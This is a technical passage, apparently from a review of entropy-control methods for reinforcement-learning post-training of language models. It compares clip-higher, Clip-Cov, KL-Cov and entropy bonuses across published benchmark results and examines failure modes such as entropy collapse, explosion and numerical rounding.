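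Recipes with one update per batch never get past this stage. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the same size for the batch and the mini-batch. In such a run, KL-Cov would behave like plain GRPO apart from rounding, and clip-higher would have no effect.

| | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens affected | Rewarded tokens with ratios between the old and new upper limits | Random 0.02% of tokens, with scores from 1 to 5 | Highest-scoring 0.2% or 0.02% |
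| Change to their update | Keeps the gradient | Removes the gradient | Adds a pull towards the sampled probability |
| Effect on the first update | None | Yes | None, apart from rounding |
| Ordinary clip | Raises the upper limit | Keeps it | Drops it |

Clip-Cov mostly stops rare tokens in wrong responses from losing probability, so it is closer to clip-low than to clip-higher. Unlike clip-low, it can act before a token's probability ratio has fallen.

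Cui and colleagues see clip-higher as a less precise version of their own method, because it adds tokens with low covariance to the update. They report an average score of about −0.03 for these tokens. An average so close to zero would be surprising if most of them were rare, because a token with a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of 1 would score −1.24 in the example above. Many of the tokens that clip-higher affected in their runs may therefore have been fairly probable or had small advantages.

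### A theoretical case for selective restraint

Lei and Baehr (2026), in *A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning*, argue that restraining a few tokens is better in theory than adding an entropy bonus. In their analysis, a bonus permanently changes the condition under which training settles, which makes the final policy suboptimal. They also argue that covariance-based methods become unbiased in the long run if the regularisation coefficient gradually shrinks to zero.

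The argument about the bonus is correct for a fixed coefficient, but the bias can be small. In the maximum-entropy formula for two tokens at a single position, with $\alpha = 0.005$, the worse token keeps a probability of 12% if their chances of success differ by one percentage point, which lowers accuracy by 0.12 percentage points. If they differ by ten points, it keeps a probability of about two in a billion. The lost accuracy can still add up over a long response and a large vocabulary.

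An entropy bonus would also benefit from a shrinking coefficient, because the bonus stops changing where training settles as $\alpha$ goes to zero. Comparing a fixed bonus with a shrinking covariance penalty therefore gives the penalty an advantage unrelated to selecting tokens. Cui and colleagues kept their penalty's coefficient $\beta$ fixed at 1.

KL-Cov may not need a shrinking coefficient, because its penalty measures distance from the latest sampling model, which moves along with training. Once the policy stops changing, the distance and the penalty are both zero. Clip-Cov, by contrast, also removes gradients on the first update. Where the pushes from rewarded and penalised tokens would exactly balance, removing some of the pushes from penalised tokens upsets the balance. This bias is small because few tokens are involved, but it lasts as long as there are eligible tokens.

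Lei and Baehr's framework and the analysis by Cui and colleagues both use the softmax formula for entropy change. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) objects that the analysis by Cui and colleagues considers only how learning a token affects that token itself. Because tokens share weights, a method that restrains only 0.02% of them may still affect many others.

The largest gap in the argument is that an unbiased method doesn't necessarily produce a good policy. Plain policy-gradient training has no entropy term to bias it, and *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* notes that such methods are generally guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. A collapsed policy can be such a point, so an unbiased method can still collapse.

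*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* attributes the weakness of entropy bonuses to how rare good responses are. In a small synthetic test, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when fewer than 5 were. Selective methods such as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov avoid this problem because they do not reward uncertainty. Whether they also lead to better answers within a few thousand updates has to be tested experimentally.

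## Which methods give the more accurate models?

In tests by Cui and colleagues, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both gave more accurate models than clip-higher or plain GRPO. Other groups have since also tested them against an entropy bonus, and the most accurate method differs from study to study. Most of the gaps are only a few points, and several reverse when the same scores are averaged differently.

### The original comparison

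Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The documentation of verl gives their scores. The table shows three of the benchmarks, the published average over all seven, and the plain mean of the seven scores:

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Published average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
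| 7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| 7B, clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 79.2 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 80.8 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| 32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| 32B, clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

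The published averages differ from the plain means of the columns, and the documentation gives no weights that would explain the difference. This affects the ranking at 7B, where KL-Cov has the highest published average but Clip-Cov has the highest plain mean. At 32B, KL-Cov is highest on both measures, but its lead over Clip-Cov is 1.9 points in the published averages and 1.0 in the plain means.

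About two thirds of KL-Cov's gain over GRPO at 32B comes from the two AIME sets, which have only 60 problems between them. On AIME 2024, KL-Cov gained 15.0 points over GRPO and clip-higher gained 13.8, a difference of about a third of a problem. KL-Cov's lead over clip-higher is larger on AIME 2025, at 8.5 points, and on MATH500, at 7.4 points, where clip-higher scored 7 points below GRPO.

These are the best results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov in any comparison, and the gains at 32B are large. Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on the AMC competition problems at both model sizes, although the documentation describes improvements on every benchmark. The table has no row for an entropy bonus, so it can't show whether Clip-Cov and KL-Cov improve on it.

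### A comparison that includes the bonus

Jin and colleagues ran the most complete comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method in the same framework, on the same data and with four updates per batch. They used an adaptive entropy bonus, whose coefficient rose whenever entropy fell below a target. They tried targets of 0.37 nats (the model's entropy before training) and 0.2 nats.

The mean@64 and pass@64 columns are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500, AMC 2023 and Minerva, a set of 272 university science problems. Multiplying each benchmark's pass@64 score by its number of problems and adding the results gives how many of the 872 problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

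| Training method | Mean@64 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Problems solved at least once | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 71.3 | 677 | 0.018 |
| Clip-higher | 44.0 | 73.8 | 718 | 0.539 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 706 | 0.309 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 690 | 0.197 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0 | 75.8 | 725 | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5 | 74.4 | 709 | 0.197 |
| Random removal of rewarded tokens | 44.9 | 73.1 | 708 | 0.058 |
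| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1 | 74.4 | 732 | 0.118 |

The methods have similar mean accuracy. All the scores lie within 2.3 points of each other, and the adaptive entropy bonus had both the highest and the lowest, depending on its target. Changing that target therefore affected accuracy more than switching from the bonus to any other method. With the better target, the bonus beat plain GRPO by only 0.4 points.

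Even that small lead depends on including AIME 2025 in the average, though the researchers had also used it to choose each method's best checkpoint. Among the methods run with four updates, GRPO had the highest mean over the other four benchmarks, at 52.5%. The better entropy bonus averaged 52.0%, Clip-Cov 51.7%, Clip-higher 51.0% and KL-Cov 50.4%.

GRPO holds that position largely because of its mean score of 75.4% on AMC 2023, where no other row of the table exceeded 70%. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, so a seven-point gap is about three problems.

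The results for pass@64 are clearer. Every method that preserved entropy solved more problems at least once in 64 attempts than GRPO with four updates, and Clip-Cov solved 48 more. Chance in the selection of benchmark problems is unlikely to explain this difference, because it would give a standard error of about 16 if the two results were independent, and the error should be smaller when both models are tested on the same problems. A lucky training run could still explain the difference.

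The last row of the table weakens the case for the special methods. Plain GRPO with one update per batch solved 732 problems at least once, seven more than Clip-Cov. Its mean accuracy was also higher when every problem counts equally, at 60.1%, compared with 57.5% for Clip-Cov, 57.2% for the better bonus and 54.0% for KL-Cov. The published average hides this lead because it counts one AIME problem as much as 17 MATH500 problems. An engineer might therefore get wider coverage of problems by reusing samples less, without adding a new method, although each batch then yields fewer updates.

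The models were also tested on two benchmarks outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GRPO with four updates averaged 12.4%, compared with 7.9% for Clip-Cov, 7.6% for KL-Cov, 6.3% for the better entropy bonus and 5.9% for clip-higher. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, all five scored between 29.7% and 31.4%. So the methods that broadened the range of solved mathematics problems did not improve the code results here, and may have made them worse.

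### Removing random tokens instead

Jin and colleagues tested Clip-Cov's distinctive selection rule against a control. In every update, Clip-Cov removes the gradients of tokens with high covariance scores. The control removed the same proportion of gradients, but from randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. If covariance identifies the tokens that matter, Clip-Cov should do better than the control.

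Clip-Cov and the control had practically the same mean@64, at 45.0% and 44.9%. Clip-Cov was 2.7 points ahead on pass@64, but 2.0 of those points came from three AIME problems, one from 2024 and two from 2025. Final entropy was 0.209 nats with Clip-Cov, 0.058 with the control and 0.018 with GRPO. Jin and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weight of rewarded tokens effectively controls entropy while keeping good performance.

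One reason to doubt that conclusion is that Clip-Cov removes at most one token in 5,000. Removing so few at random barely changes the expected update, because the remaining rewarded tokens push in the same direction on average. It would be surprising if this tripled the final entropy and let the model solve 31 more problems.

A simpler explanation is that the control was nearly a second run of GRPO and two such runs can differ this much. If so, the differences between their scores are a rough measure of the noise, and many of the gaps between methods are no larger. The two runs differed by 0.1 points on average mean@64, but by 1.9 on pass@64, 3.5 on LiveCodeBench and 7.3 on AMC 2023.

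The control also takes its tokens from correct responses, unlike Clip-Cov. A closer test would remove either random tokens from wrong responses or improbable tokens chosen regardless of advantage. The current result suggests that selecting tokens by covariance helps preserve entropy, but gives no evidence that it raises average accuracy.

### What happened on Llama

Jin and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but did not test an entropy bonus, clip-higher, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov on it. The closest method they tested was their own, which lowers the weight of rewarded tokens whenever entropy is below a target. With four updates per batch, it left the model with five times as much entropy as GRPO did but scored about the same, with a mean@64 of 21.6% against GRPO's 21.4% and a pass@64 of 57.1% against 57.4%.

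Reducing the number of updates had a larger effect. With one update per batch, GRPO's mean@64 on the Llama model rose to 26.0%, while pass@64 fell to 53.7%. On the Qwen model, the same change lowered mean@64 slightly and raised pass@64. The benefit of reusing samples less therefore seems to depend on the model too, and the Llama results don't show which of the four entropy methods works best.

### Short responses and a small model

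*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* includes a fixed entropy bonus alongside Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Its main comparison used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that had already learned from the responses of a much stronger reasoning model. The researchers tested it on six mathematics benchmarks with 8, 16 and 32 samples per problem, then averaged all 18 scores:

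| Training method | Average mean@k (%) | Average pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 34.9 | 61.6 |
| GRPO with a fixed bonus of 0.001 | 40.8 | 65.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.9 | 63.2 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 63.0 |

In this experiment, Clip-Cov had the best mean and the entropy bonus had the best pass@k, the reverse of the order in Jin and colleagues' experiment. KL-Cov was slightly behind the bonus on both measures.

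The entropy bonus, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov all beat GRPO by about six points or more on the mean score, but GRPO is an unusually weak baseline because training with it made the model worse. The cause may be the limit of 2,048 tokens per response during training. The model normally writes long solutions, and a solution cut off at the limit earns no reward, so training favours short ones. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, GRPO's test responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 2,900 for the bonus, and GRPO scored about seven points below the untrained model. Much of the apparent gain from preserving entropy may come from avoiding this loss. The mean score rose above the untrained model's by 3.0 points with the bonus, 4.1 with Clip-Cov and 2.9 with KL-Cov.

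The entropy bonus's lead on pass@k also comes from only a few problems. About 70% of its advantage over Clip-Cov comes from AIME 2024 with 8 and 16 samples, where the model trained with the bonus solved 18 problems and the one trained with Clip-Cov solved 14. With 32 samples, both solved 21. For Clip-Cov, pass@32 on AIME 2025 was lower than pass@16. This could not happen if the 32 samples included the 16, so the researchers must have drawn new samples for each test, and the scores changed by several problems between draws.

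They also compared the bonus with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did not include Clip-Cov or KL-Cov in that comparison. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the bonus raised mean@16 from 38.7% to 39.6% and pass@16 from 60.7% to 62.8%. The 0.9-point gain in mean@16 is much smaller than on the 1.5B model, and closer to the 0.4 points that Jin and colleagues measured with an adaptive bonus.

### Few examples, outside mathematics

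In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu and colleagues compared methods for subjects with little training data. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 problems from medicine, physics or programming, together with 384 common-sense questions. The table gives the average of two benchmarks per subject. It includes plain GRPO with common-sense questions chosen at random, and with questions chosen for their difficulty and the varied responses they produced:

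| Training method | Medicine | Physics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, random questions | 42.0 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| GRPO, selected questions | 43.0 | 35.3 | 37.4 |
| Fixed bonus of 0.001 | 42.8 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Clip-higher | 42.6 | 34.5 | 39.2 |
| KL-Cov | 44.0 | 35.6 | 38.6 |

KL-Cov beat the entropy bonus in all three subjects, by 1.2 points in medicine and physics and 0.3 in code. Clip-higher came first in code, but it solved only one more problem than KL-Cov on each of the two programming benchmarks.

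However, these runs made only one update per batch, so clip-higher should match plain GRPO on the same questions, and KL-Cov should differ from GRPO only through rounding. Yet on code, clip-higher scored 1.8 points above GRPO trained on selected questions and 3.3 points above GRPO trained on random ones. The gap is probably due to chance, whichever set the researchers used for clip-higher.

The same reasoning applies to KL-Cov's 1.4-point lead over clip-higher in medicine. The two algorithms were nearly identical here, so a gap of that size between the entropy bonus and KL-Cov is weak evidence that either is better. Liu and colleagues reasonably used each method's default settings, but the defaults for clip-higher and KL-Cov come from recipes that make several updates per batch.

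### The leader changes with model size

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over 8,000 problems. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In the main test, each model always picked its most probable next token, so it gave one answer per problem. The comparison includes DAPO but no entropy bonus.

The published averages give equal weight to five benchmarks. The numbers of problems solved follow from the individual scores, taking Minerva as a subset of 40 problems because all its scores are multiples of 2.5%:

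| Training method | 3B average (%) | 3B problems solved (of 640) | 7B average (%) | 7B problems solved (of 640) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.4 | 342 | 31.7 | 392 |
| DAPO | 24.4 | 344 | 33.4 | 420 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 | 355 | 28.6 | 391 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 | 334 | 35.7 | 384 |

Clip-Cov has the highest published average of these methods at 3B and KL-Cov has the lowest, but their positions are reversed at 7B. The 7B Clip-Cov run later failed, so its score comes from the last checkpoint before the failure.

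At 7B, KL-Cov's average over the five benchmarks is 2.3 points higher than DAPO's. KL-Cov solved 23 of the 40 AMC problems and DAPO solved 18. Those five extra problems add 2.5 points to KL-Cov's average, so without them DAPO would be slightly ahead. DAPO solved 43 more of the 500 MATH500 problems, so KL-Cov comes last at both sizes when every problem counts equally.

Both ways of averaging are reasonable. Weighting each benchmark equally keeps MATH500 from dominating the harder competitions, but it also gives chance results on the small benchmarks more influence. A method that was much better than the others would lead under both averages.

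*MGE-PO* (2026), which introduces another entropy-aware training method, reports results for Qwen2.5-7B on two larger sets, with 64 samples per problem. KL-Cov scored 36.3% on Minerva's 272 problems and 39.9% on 674 olympiad problems, while Clip-Cov scored 35.1% and 38.4%. The published margins imply that GRPO scored about 35.4% and 37.4%. KL-Cov's lead on both sets gives some support to the original finding at 7B, but Clip-Cov scored about the same as GRPO on Minerva and only a point higher on the olympiad problems.

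Going by the same margins, DAPO scored more than 13 points below KL-Cov on Minerva and almost 10 below it on the olympiad problems. Yu and colleagues, however, found DAPO slightly ahead of KL-Cov on Minerva for a model of the same family and size. A disagreement this large suggests that implementation details or the training budget can matter more than the choice of method.

Which method is more accurate can also depend on whether one keeps the last checkpoint or the best one. *Two is better than one* compares GRPO with and without KL-Cov on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the end of training, KL-Cov scored 55.6% on MATH500 and plain GRPO scored 54.8%, a difference of four problems. But plain GRPO had reached 58.4% at step 80, while KL-Cov's best checkpoint scored about 57.4%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, KL-Cov was ahead at each of the last five checkpoints.

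### How many runs would it take?

Most of these comparisons, including DAPO's ablation study, report only one score per method, so they cannot show how much scores vary between training runs.

In the three-seed experiments by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 3.1 points for mean@32 and 2.6 to 4.7 for pass@32, depending on the clipping setting. Even with the smallest of these deviations, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points for mean@32 and 3.7 for pass@32. By this rough standard, the differences in mean accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured are within the noise, and Clip-Cov's 4.6-point lead over GRPO on pass@64 is only slightly larger than one standard error.

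Other runs by Jin and colleagues suggest that the noise can be smaller. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one update per batch on random subsets of 1,246 to 10,001 problems and on the full set of about 17,000. Across these five runs, mean@64 varied by only 0.9 points and pass@64 by 1.8, despite the different amounts of data. If runs with four updates per batch were equally steady, Clip-Cov's gain in pass@64 over GRPO would be convincing, but the differences in mean accuracy would still be small.

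If the standard deviation between runs is one point, researchers would need about 16 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level. If it is two points, they would need about 63. Nobody has done close to that many runs for the four methods, and doing so at 32B would be very expensive. Larger differences, such as the 6.4 points that Cui and colleagues found for KL-Cov at 32B, need far fewer runs, so a few repetitions with models of that size would be especially informative.

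### Unequal tuning

Methods also differ in how much tuning they receive. Cui and colleagues chose the settings of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on their own models, and later studies mostly copied them. The KL-Cov runs on the 1.5B and 1.7B models both penalised 0.02% of tokens, the share that Cui and colleagues used for a model about twenty times as large. *PAEC* (2026), another comparison of these methods, also used 0.02%, but set the penalty's coefficient to 0.1 instead of the original 1. KL-Cov may therefore have been weaker in these tests than its inventors intended.

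The 1.5B and 1.7B experiments also fixed the coefficient of the entropy bonus, at 0.001, and *PAEC* used 0.0008. Because a bonus is so sensitive to this number, a test with one value is weak evidence of how a well-tuned bonus could perform. Jin and colleagues tried two targets for their bonus but only one setting each for clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The bonus had the best mean of the four methods with one target and the worst with the other.

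Most of these studies introduce their own method, which then scores highest in the main comparison. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, though this doesn't make the baseline results wrong. A fairer test would give every method the same number of trial runs and choose settings on problems excluded from the final score.

### Nearly all the models are Qwen

Every comparison above that includes Clip-Cov or KL-Cov used a Qwen model or a model derived from one. Qwen's mathematics models can improve on MATH500 even when trained with random rewards, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that training improved their reasoning. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also include some of the older benchmark problems, so Jin and colleagues used AIME 2025 to choose their checkpoints.

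The studies do not justify a general ranking of the four methods by accuracy. KL-Cov has the strongest single result, on a 32B model, but nobody has tested it against an entropy bonus at that size. On smaller models, an entropy bonus with a suitable coefficient or target achieves about the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Clip-higher has the least consistent record of the four. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, it raised pass@64 but lowered the mean by a point.

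There is little evidence from other kinds of model. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a vision model to outline objects in images, with and without Clip-Cov. Clip-Cov raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of outlines that were right, from 59.1 to 59.4. Four of the six categories improved, by at most half a point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a language model as an agent, credits Clip-Cov with better accuracy on single-hop questions, which need only one step of searching. Neither paper compares Clip-Cov with an equally tuned entropy bonus.

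## How does each method fail in training?

Most of the accuracy scores above come from the last or best checkpoint of a run that finished, but some runs break down before finishing. Entropy can keep falling despite the method meant to preserve it, or rise until the output is incoherent. The model can also stop completing its answers.

Four commonly logged numbers help to tell these failures apart. Reward variance here means the spread of rewards among the responses to one prompt.

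| Failure | Entropy | Response length | Reward variance | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls towards zero | Varies | Shrinks because responses agree | Levels off |
| Explosion | Climbs and does not come back | Can grow as gibberish spreads | Shrinks because most responses fail | Stalls or falls |
| Runaway length | Varies | Reaches the token limit | Vanishes because few responses finish | Drops to near zero |

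Reward variance shrinks in all three cases, so an engineer also needs the average reward to distinguish a collapsed run from the other two failures. Many of the groups with identical rewards contain only correct answers in a collapsed run, while nearly all of them contain only wrong answers in the other two.

### Clip-higher: drift in either direction

Clip-higher has no target for entropy, so entropy can drift. In the run by Jin and colleagues, it rose from 0.37 to 0.54 nats. For a choice between two tokens, that is a shift from probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.77 and 0.23. The model's output was still far from random noise, but on average the model was less accurate than the plain GRPO model in both mathematics and programming.

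More updates per batch made entropy rise faster, whereas under symmetric clipping they had made it fall further. Reusing samples therefore seems to amplify whichever trend in entropy the clipping limits allow. One reason is that the upper limit has no effect until a token's ratio passes 1.2, which takes several updates. An upper limit that works with two updates per batch may be too loose with 16.

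Petrenko and colleagues saw a stronger version of this drift when they trained Qwen3-32B on AppWorld's app-based tasks with DAPO's clipping limits. They trained on each batch twice, and entropy rose uncontrollably.

Rising entropy alone doesn't show that training is failing, since *DAPO* reported a slow rise alongside better accuracy. If validation accuracy stalls while entropy and response length both climb, the extra entropy more likely comes from gibberish. Reading a few responses is a quick way to check.

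### Why hard problems can make entropy explode

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it could hardly ever solve, testing it with up to 128 attempts per problem and 32,000 tokens per attempt. After enough training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced some correct responses on about 6% of these problems.

The researchers then tried to increase exploration. One run added an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, and another raised the upper clipping limit as in DAPO. Entropy exploded in both runs. With the bonus, this happened early in training and entropy did not recover. The share of problems with at least one correct response in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. The outcome also depended heavily on the exact upper limit.

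They had raised the limit so that the model could learn more from rare correct responses, and they didn't expect entropy to jump. Their explanation is that a correct response to a hard problem contains tokens the model considers unlikely. The update raises the probability of these tokens, but one or a few gradient steps can't make the model confident in them, so it becomes less sure of its usual choice without settling on a new one.

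Shifting probability only partway from a common token to a rare one can increase entropy. If a position has two possible tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, its entropy is 0.056 nats. An update that swapped the two probabilities would leave entropy unchanged, but one that only raised the rare token's probability to 0.1 would increase entropy to 0.325 nats. On a hard problem, many batches may pass before another correct response raises that probability further.

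Qu and colleagues add that the tokens that gain the most probability are often words such as "wait" and "maybe", which signal a change of direction. Many continuations are plausible after these words, so writing them more often raises average entropy even if the distribution at each position stays the same. The covariance formula omits this effect because it describes one fixed position. Penalizing wrong responses sampled from an older version of the model also tends to raise entropy, and on hard problems nearly every response is wrong.

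The explanation fits the penalties-only runs of Jin and colleagues, in which entropy more than doubled. But it is brief, and it depends on small effects building up over many updates, because clip-higher gives a rare token only a tiny amount of extra room in any one update. Hard problems alone don't seem to be enough to raise entropy, because it stayed level or fell slightly in the researchers' other runs, which had no entropy bonus.

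If entropy rises while most groups still contain no correct response, the added randomness is not producing solutions, and raising the limit further is unlikely to help.

### How sensitive are the clipping limits?

Tightening the lower limit also raises entropy. Park and colleagues tried lower limits from 0.1 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, in a sweep of 15 settings, and concluded that changing the two limits can adjust entropy continuously. Much smaller steps can matter in practice. The *Magistral* engineers kept entropy stable by moving the upper limit by no more than 0.02.

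A very tight lower limit could be risky because training could then promote a nonsensical token faster than it can remove one. Suppose each batch takes a token's probability exactly to the limit. With both limits at 0.2, the probability takes about 10 batches to fall to a tenth of its value and 13 to rise tenfold. With the lower limit at 0.1, the fall takes about 22 batches and the rise still takes 13. These numbers are only a rough guide to the balance between the two limits, because the clip doesn't strictly cap the changes.

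Hao and colleagues also varied both limits. Raising the upper limit slowed the fall in entropy and could reverse it, while loosening the lower limit made the collapse worse. Both effects are in the direction that Park and colleagues' theory predicts.

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues almost removed the clip by setting the upper clipping parameter to 5 and the lower one to 0.99, so a token kept its gradient for any probability ratio between 0.01 and 6. Entropy still tended to collapse under plain GRPO, which supports the view that clipping is not the main cause of collapse. Adding an entropy bonus made entropy rise rapidly. Clip-Cov could not reliably control entropy.

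The test scores hardly reflected these differences. The model trained with the entropy bonus averaged 46.0% over six mathematics benchmarks, the Clip-Cov model 45.8% and the GRPO model 44.9%. Gaps of this size could easily be noise. Still, entropy can go out of control without hurting accuracy, at least in runs of this length.

### A rounding error that works against clip-higher

Clip-higher can also fail because of rounding. Many trainers use bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common setup, Hugging Face's Accelerate library with FSDP2, which splits a model across processors, rounds the model's outputs to BF16 by default, even when the software has calculated the log-probabilities in 32-bit precision. The trainer then calculates the probability ratio by taking the exponential of the difference between two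 rounded log-probabilities.

They prove that this makes the ratio too large on average. The rounding errors cancel on average in the logarithms, but the exponential function magnifies errors upwards more than downwards. The expected ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_{\text{observed}}] \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\left(1 + \frac{u_{\text{new}}^2 + u_{\text{old}}^2}{24}\right),$$

where $u_{\text{new}}$ and $u_{\text{old}}$ are the gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers near the two log-probabilities. An inflated ratio reaches the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. Both effects lower entropy, the opposite of what clip-higher is for.

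With rounding, the measured share of tokens hitting the upper limit rose and the share hitting the lower one fell. The bias in the formula looks too small to explain this change. A token with a probability of 0.0025 has a log-probability of about −6, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.03125 apart. The formula gives a bias of 0.008%, which would shift a ratio of 1.28 by only 0.0001.

The coarse spacing itself is a more likely cause. For such a token, the computed ratio can be 1.245 or 1.284 but nothing in between. A true ratio of 1.27 is within DAPO's upper limit, but it is computed as 1.284 about two thirds of the time, and the token then loses its gradient. Near the lower limit of 0.8, the possible values are 0.804 and 0.779. A true ratio of 0.79 should be clipped, but nearly half the time it is computed as 0.804 and is not. The spacing therefore tightens the upper limit and loosens the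 lower one, which matches the measurements. With other limits, it could have the reverse effect.

Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but the researchers still found a large effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO's limits, using three seeds per setting. Entropy collapsed in the original setup but rose rapidly when they both kept the log-probabilities in full precision and switched training from BF16 to float16 (FP16), a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision.

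The reversal needed both changes, so the rounded ratios can't be the only cause. FP16 also reduced the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the separate program that generates responses. This mismatch means the responses come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some reported cases of entropy collapse may be artefacts of numerical precision. If entropy collapses in a test of clip-higher, the cause may therefore be the software more than the method. An engineer can check by logging how often each clipping limit applies, with and without rounding. The fix doesn't guarantee stability, since in this experiment it replaced a collapse with a rapid rise in entropy, which can also become a problem. Training that makes a single update per batch avoids this error because it does not use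 the clip.

### The Clip-Cov run that stopped answering

The clearest failure of Clip-Cov is the 7B run by Yu and colleagues. At step 3,600, the model solved 60.8% of MATH500. At step 4,000 it solved 0.2%, or one problem in 500, and its accuracy stayed near zero afterwards. (The paper's main results give 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint, so the two tests presumably used different settings.)

As accuracy fell, responses grew until they hit the token limit. The share with a boxed final answer, which the grading program looks for, dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. The model had almost stopped giving final answers, so the drop in accuracy may not mean that it got worse at mathematics.

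After this happened, training provided almost no learning signal, because a group in which every response fails provides no gradient. If 1% of training responses contained an answer, about 92% of groups of eight would contain none. Yu and colleagues found that most updates around the failure had no reward variance.

Clip-Cov couldn't help. If every advantage is zero, every covariance score is also zero and no token qualifies for removal. Even with some variance left, Clip-Cov only removes gradients, and from at most one in 5,000 tokens. It can slow a harmful change, but it can't push the model back towards shorter responses.

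The other methods would not have been much better at this point. Clip-higher also acts only on tokens with non-zero advantages. KL-Cov would still penalise some tokens, because it ranks scores instead of using a window, but its penalty pulls the policy towards the model that generated the latest batch, and that model is already broken. An entropy bonus would still have a gradient, but it would make the output more random.

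A penalty for moving away from a fixed earlier model would at least push the model in a useful direction. DAPO's gradual length penalty might too, as long as some responses end before others and therefore earn different rewards. DAPO's other length measure leaves cut-off responses out of the update, which would remove the little signal that remains. The simplest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the failure and change the settings.

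None of this proves that Clip-Cov caused the breakdown. It could have contributed by exempting improbable tokens in long, wrong responses from penalties, but it affects so few tokens that its influence would be weak. Yu and colleagues trained two models with each of six objectives, and one of the 12 runs failed. If every run had been equally likely to fail, the chance of the failure occurring in a Clip-Cov run would have been one in six. The other Clip-Cov run, on the 3B model, finished normally.

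### What could go wrong with KL-Cov?

KL-Cov finished training at both model sizes in the same experiment. Two runs are too few to show that it is safer than Clip-Cov, but KL-Cov's design suggests where problems could arise.

verl's version drops the ordinary clip, so at least 99.8% of tokens have no limit on their ratios in the published settings. Training without a clip can break down, as it did in the Llama run by Chen and colleagues. The nearly unclipped runs by Hao and colleagues still produced usable models, so the danger probably depends on the model and the recipe. Anyone using KL-Cov has good reason to log the largest probability ratio and the size of the gradient, since a spike in either could appear before accuracy falls.

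BF16 rounding may also make the penalty erratic. KL-Cov mostly selects improbable tokens, whose log-probabilities are far from zero, where BF16 is coarsest. If the log-probability of the token in the earlier example changes by 0.01, the change after rounding is zero about two thirds of the time and 0.031 otherwise. The penalty has no gradient when the rounded change is zero, and its full gradient otherwise. Keeping log-probabilities in full precision would avoid this.

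KL-Cov can also fail less noticeably in recipes that make one update per batch. It has almost no effect there, so the logged entropy would fall as it does with plain GRPO. An engineer might conclude that the penalty is too weak and raise its coefficient, but the penalty has no gradient for the coefficient to scale.

### Five versions of a search agent

The book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes trying several of these methods, one after another, on the same agent. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with LoRA to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

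| Version | Entropy control | What entropy did |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps |
| v2 | Large fixed bonus | Exploded into noise |
| v3 | Smaller fixed bonus | Found no stable level |
| v4 | Clip-higher | Collapsed, but later than in v1 |
| v5 | Clip-Cov with an upper limit of 0.28 | Swung up and down, then eased from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats by step 750 |

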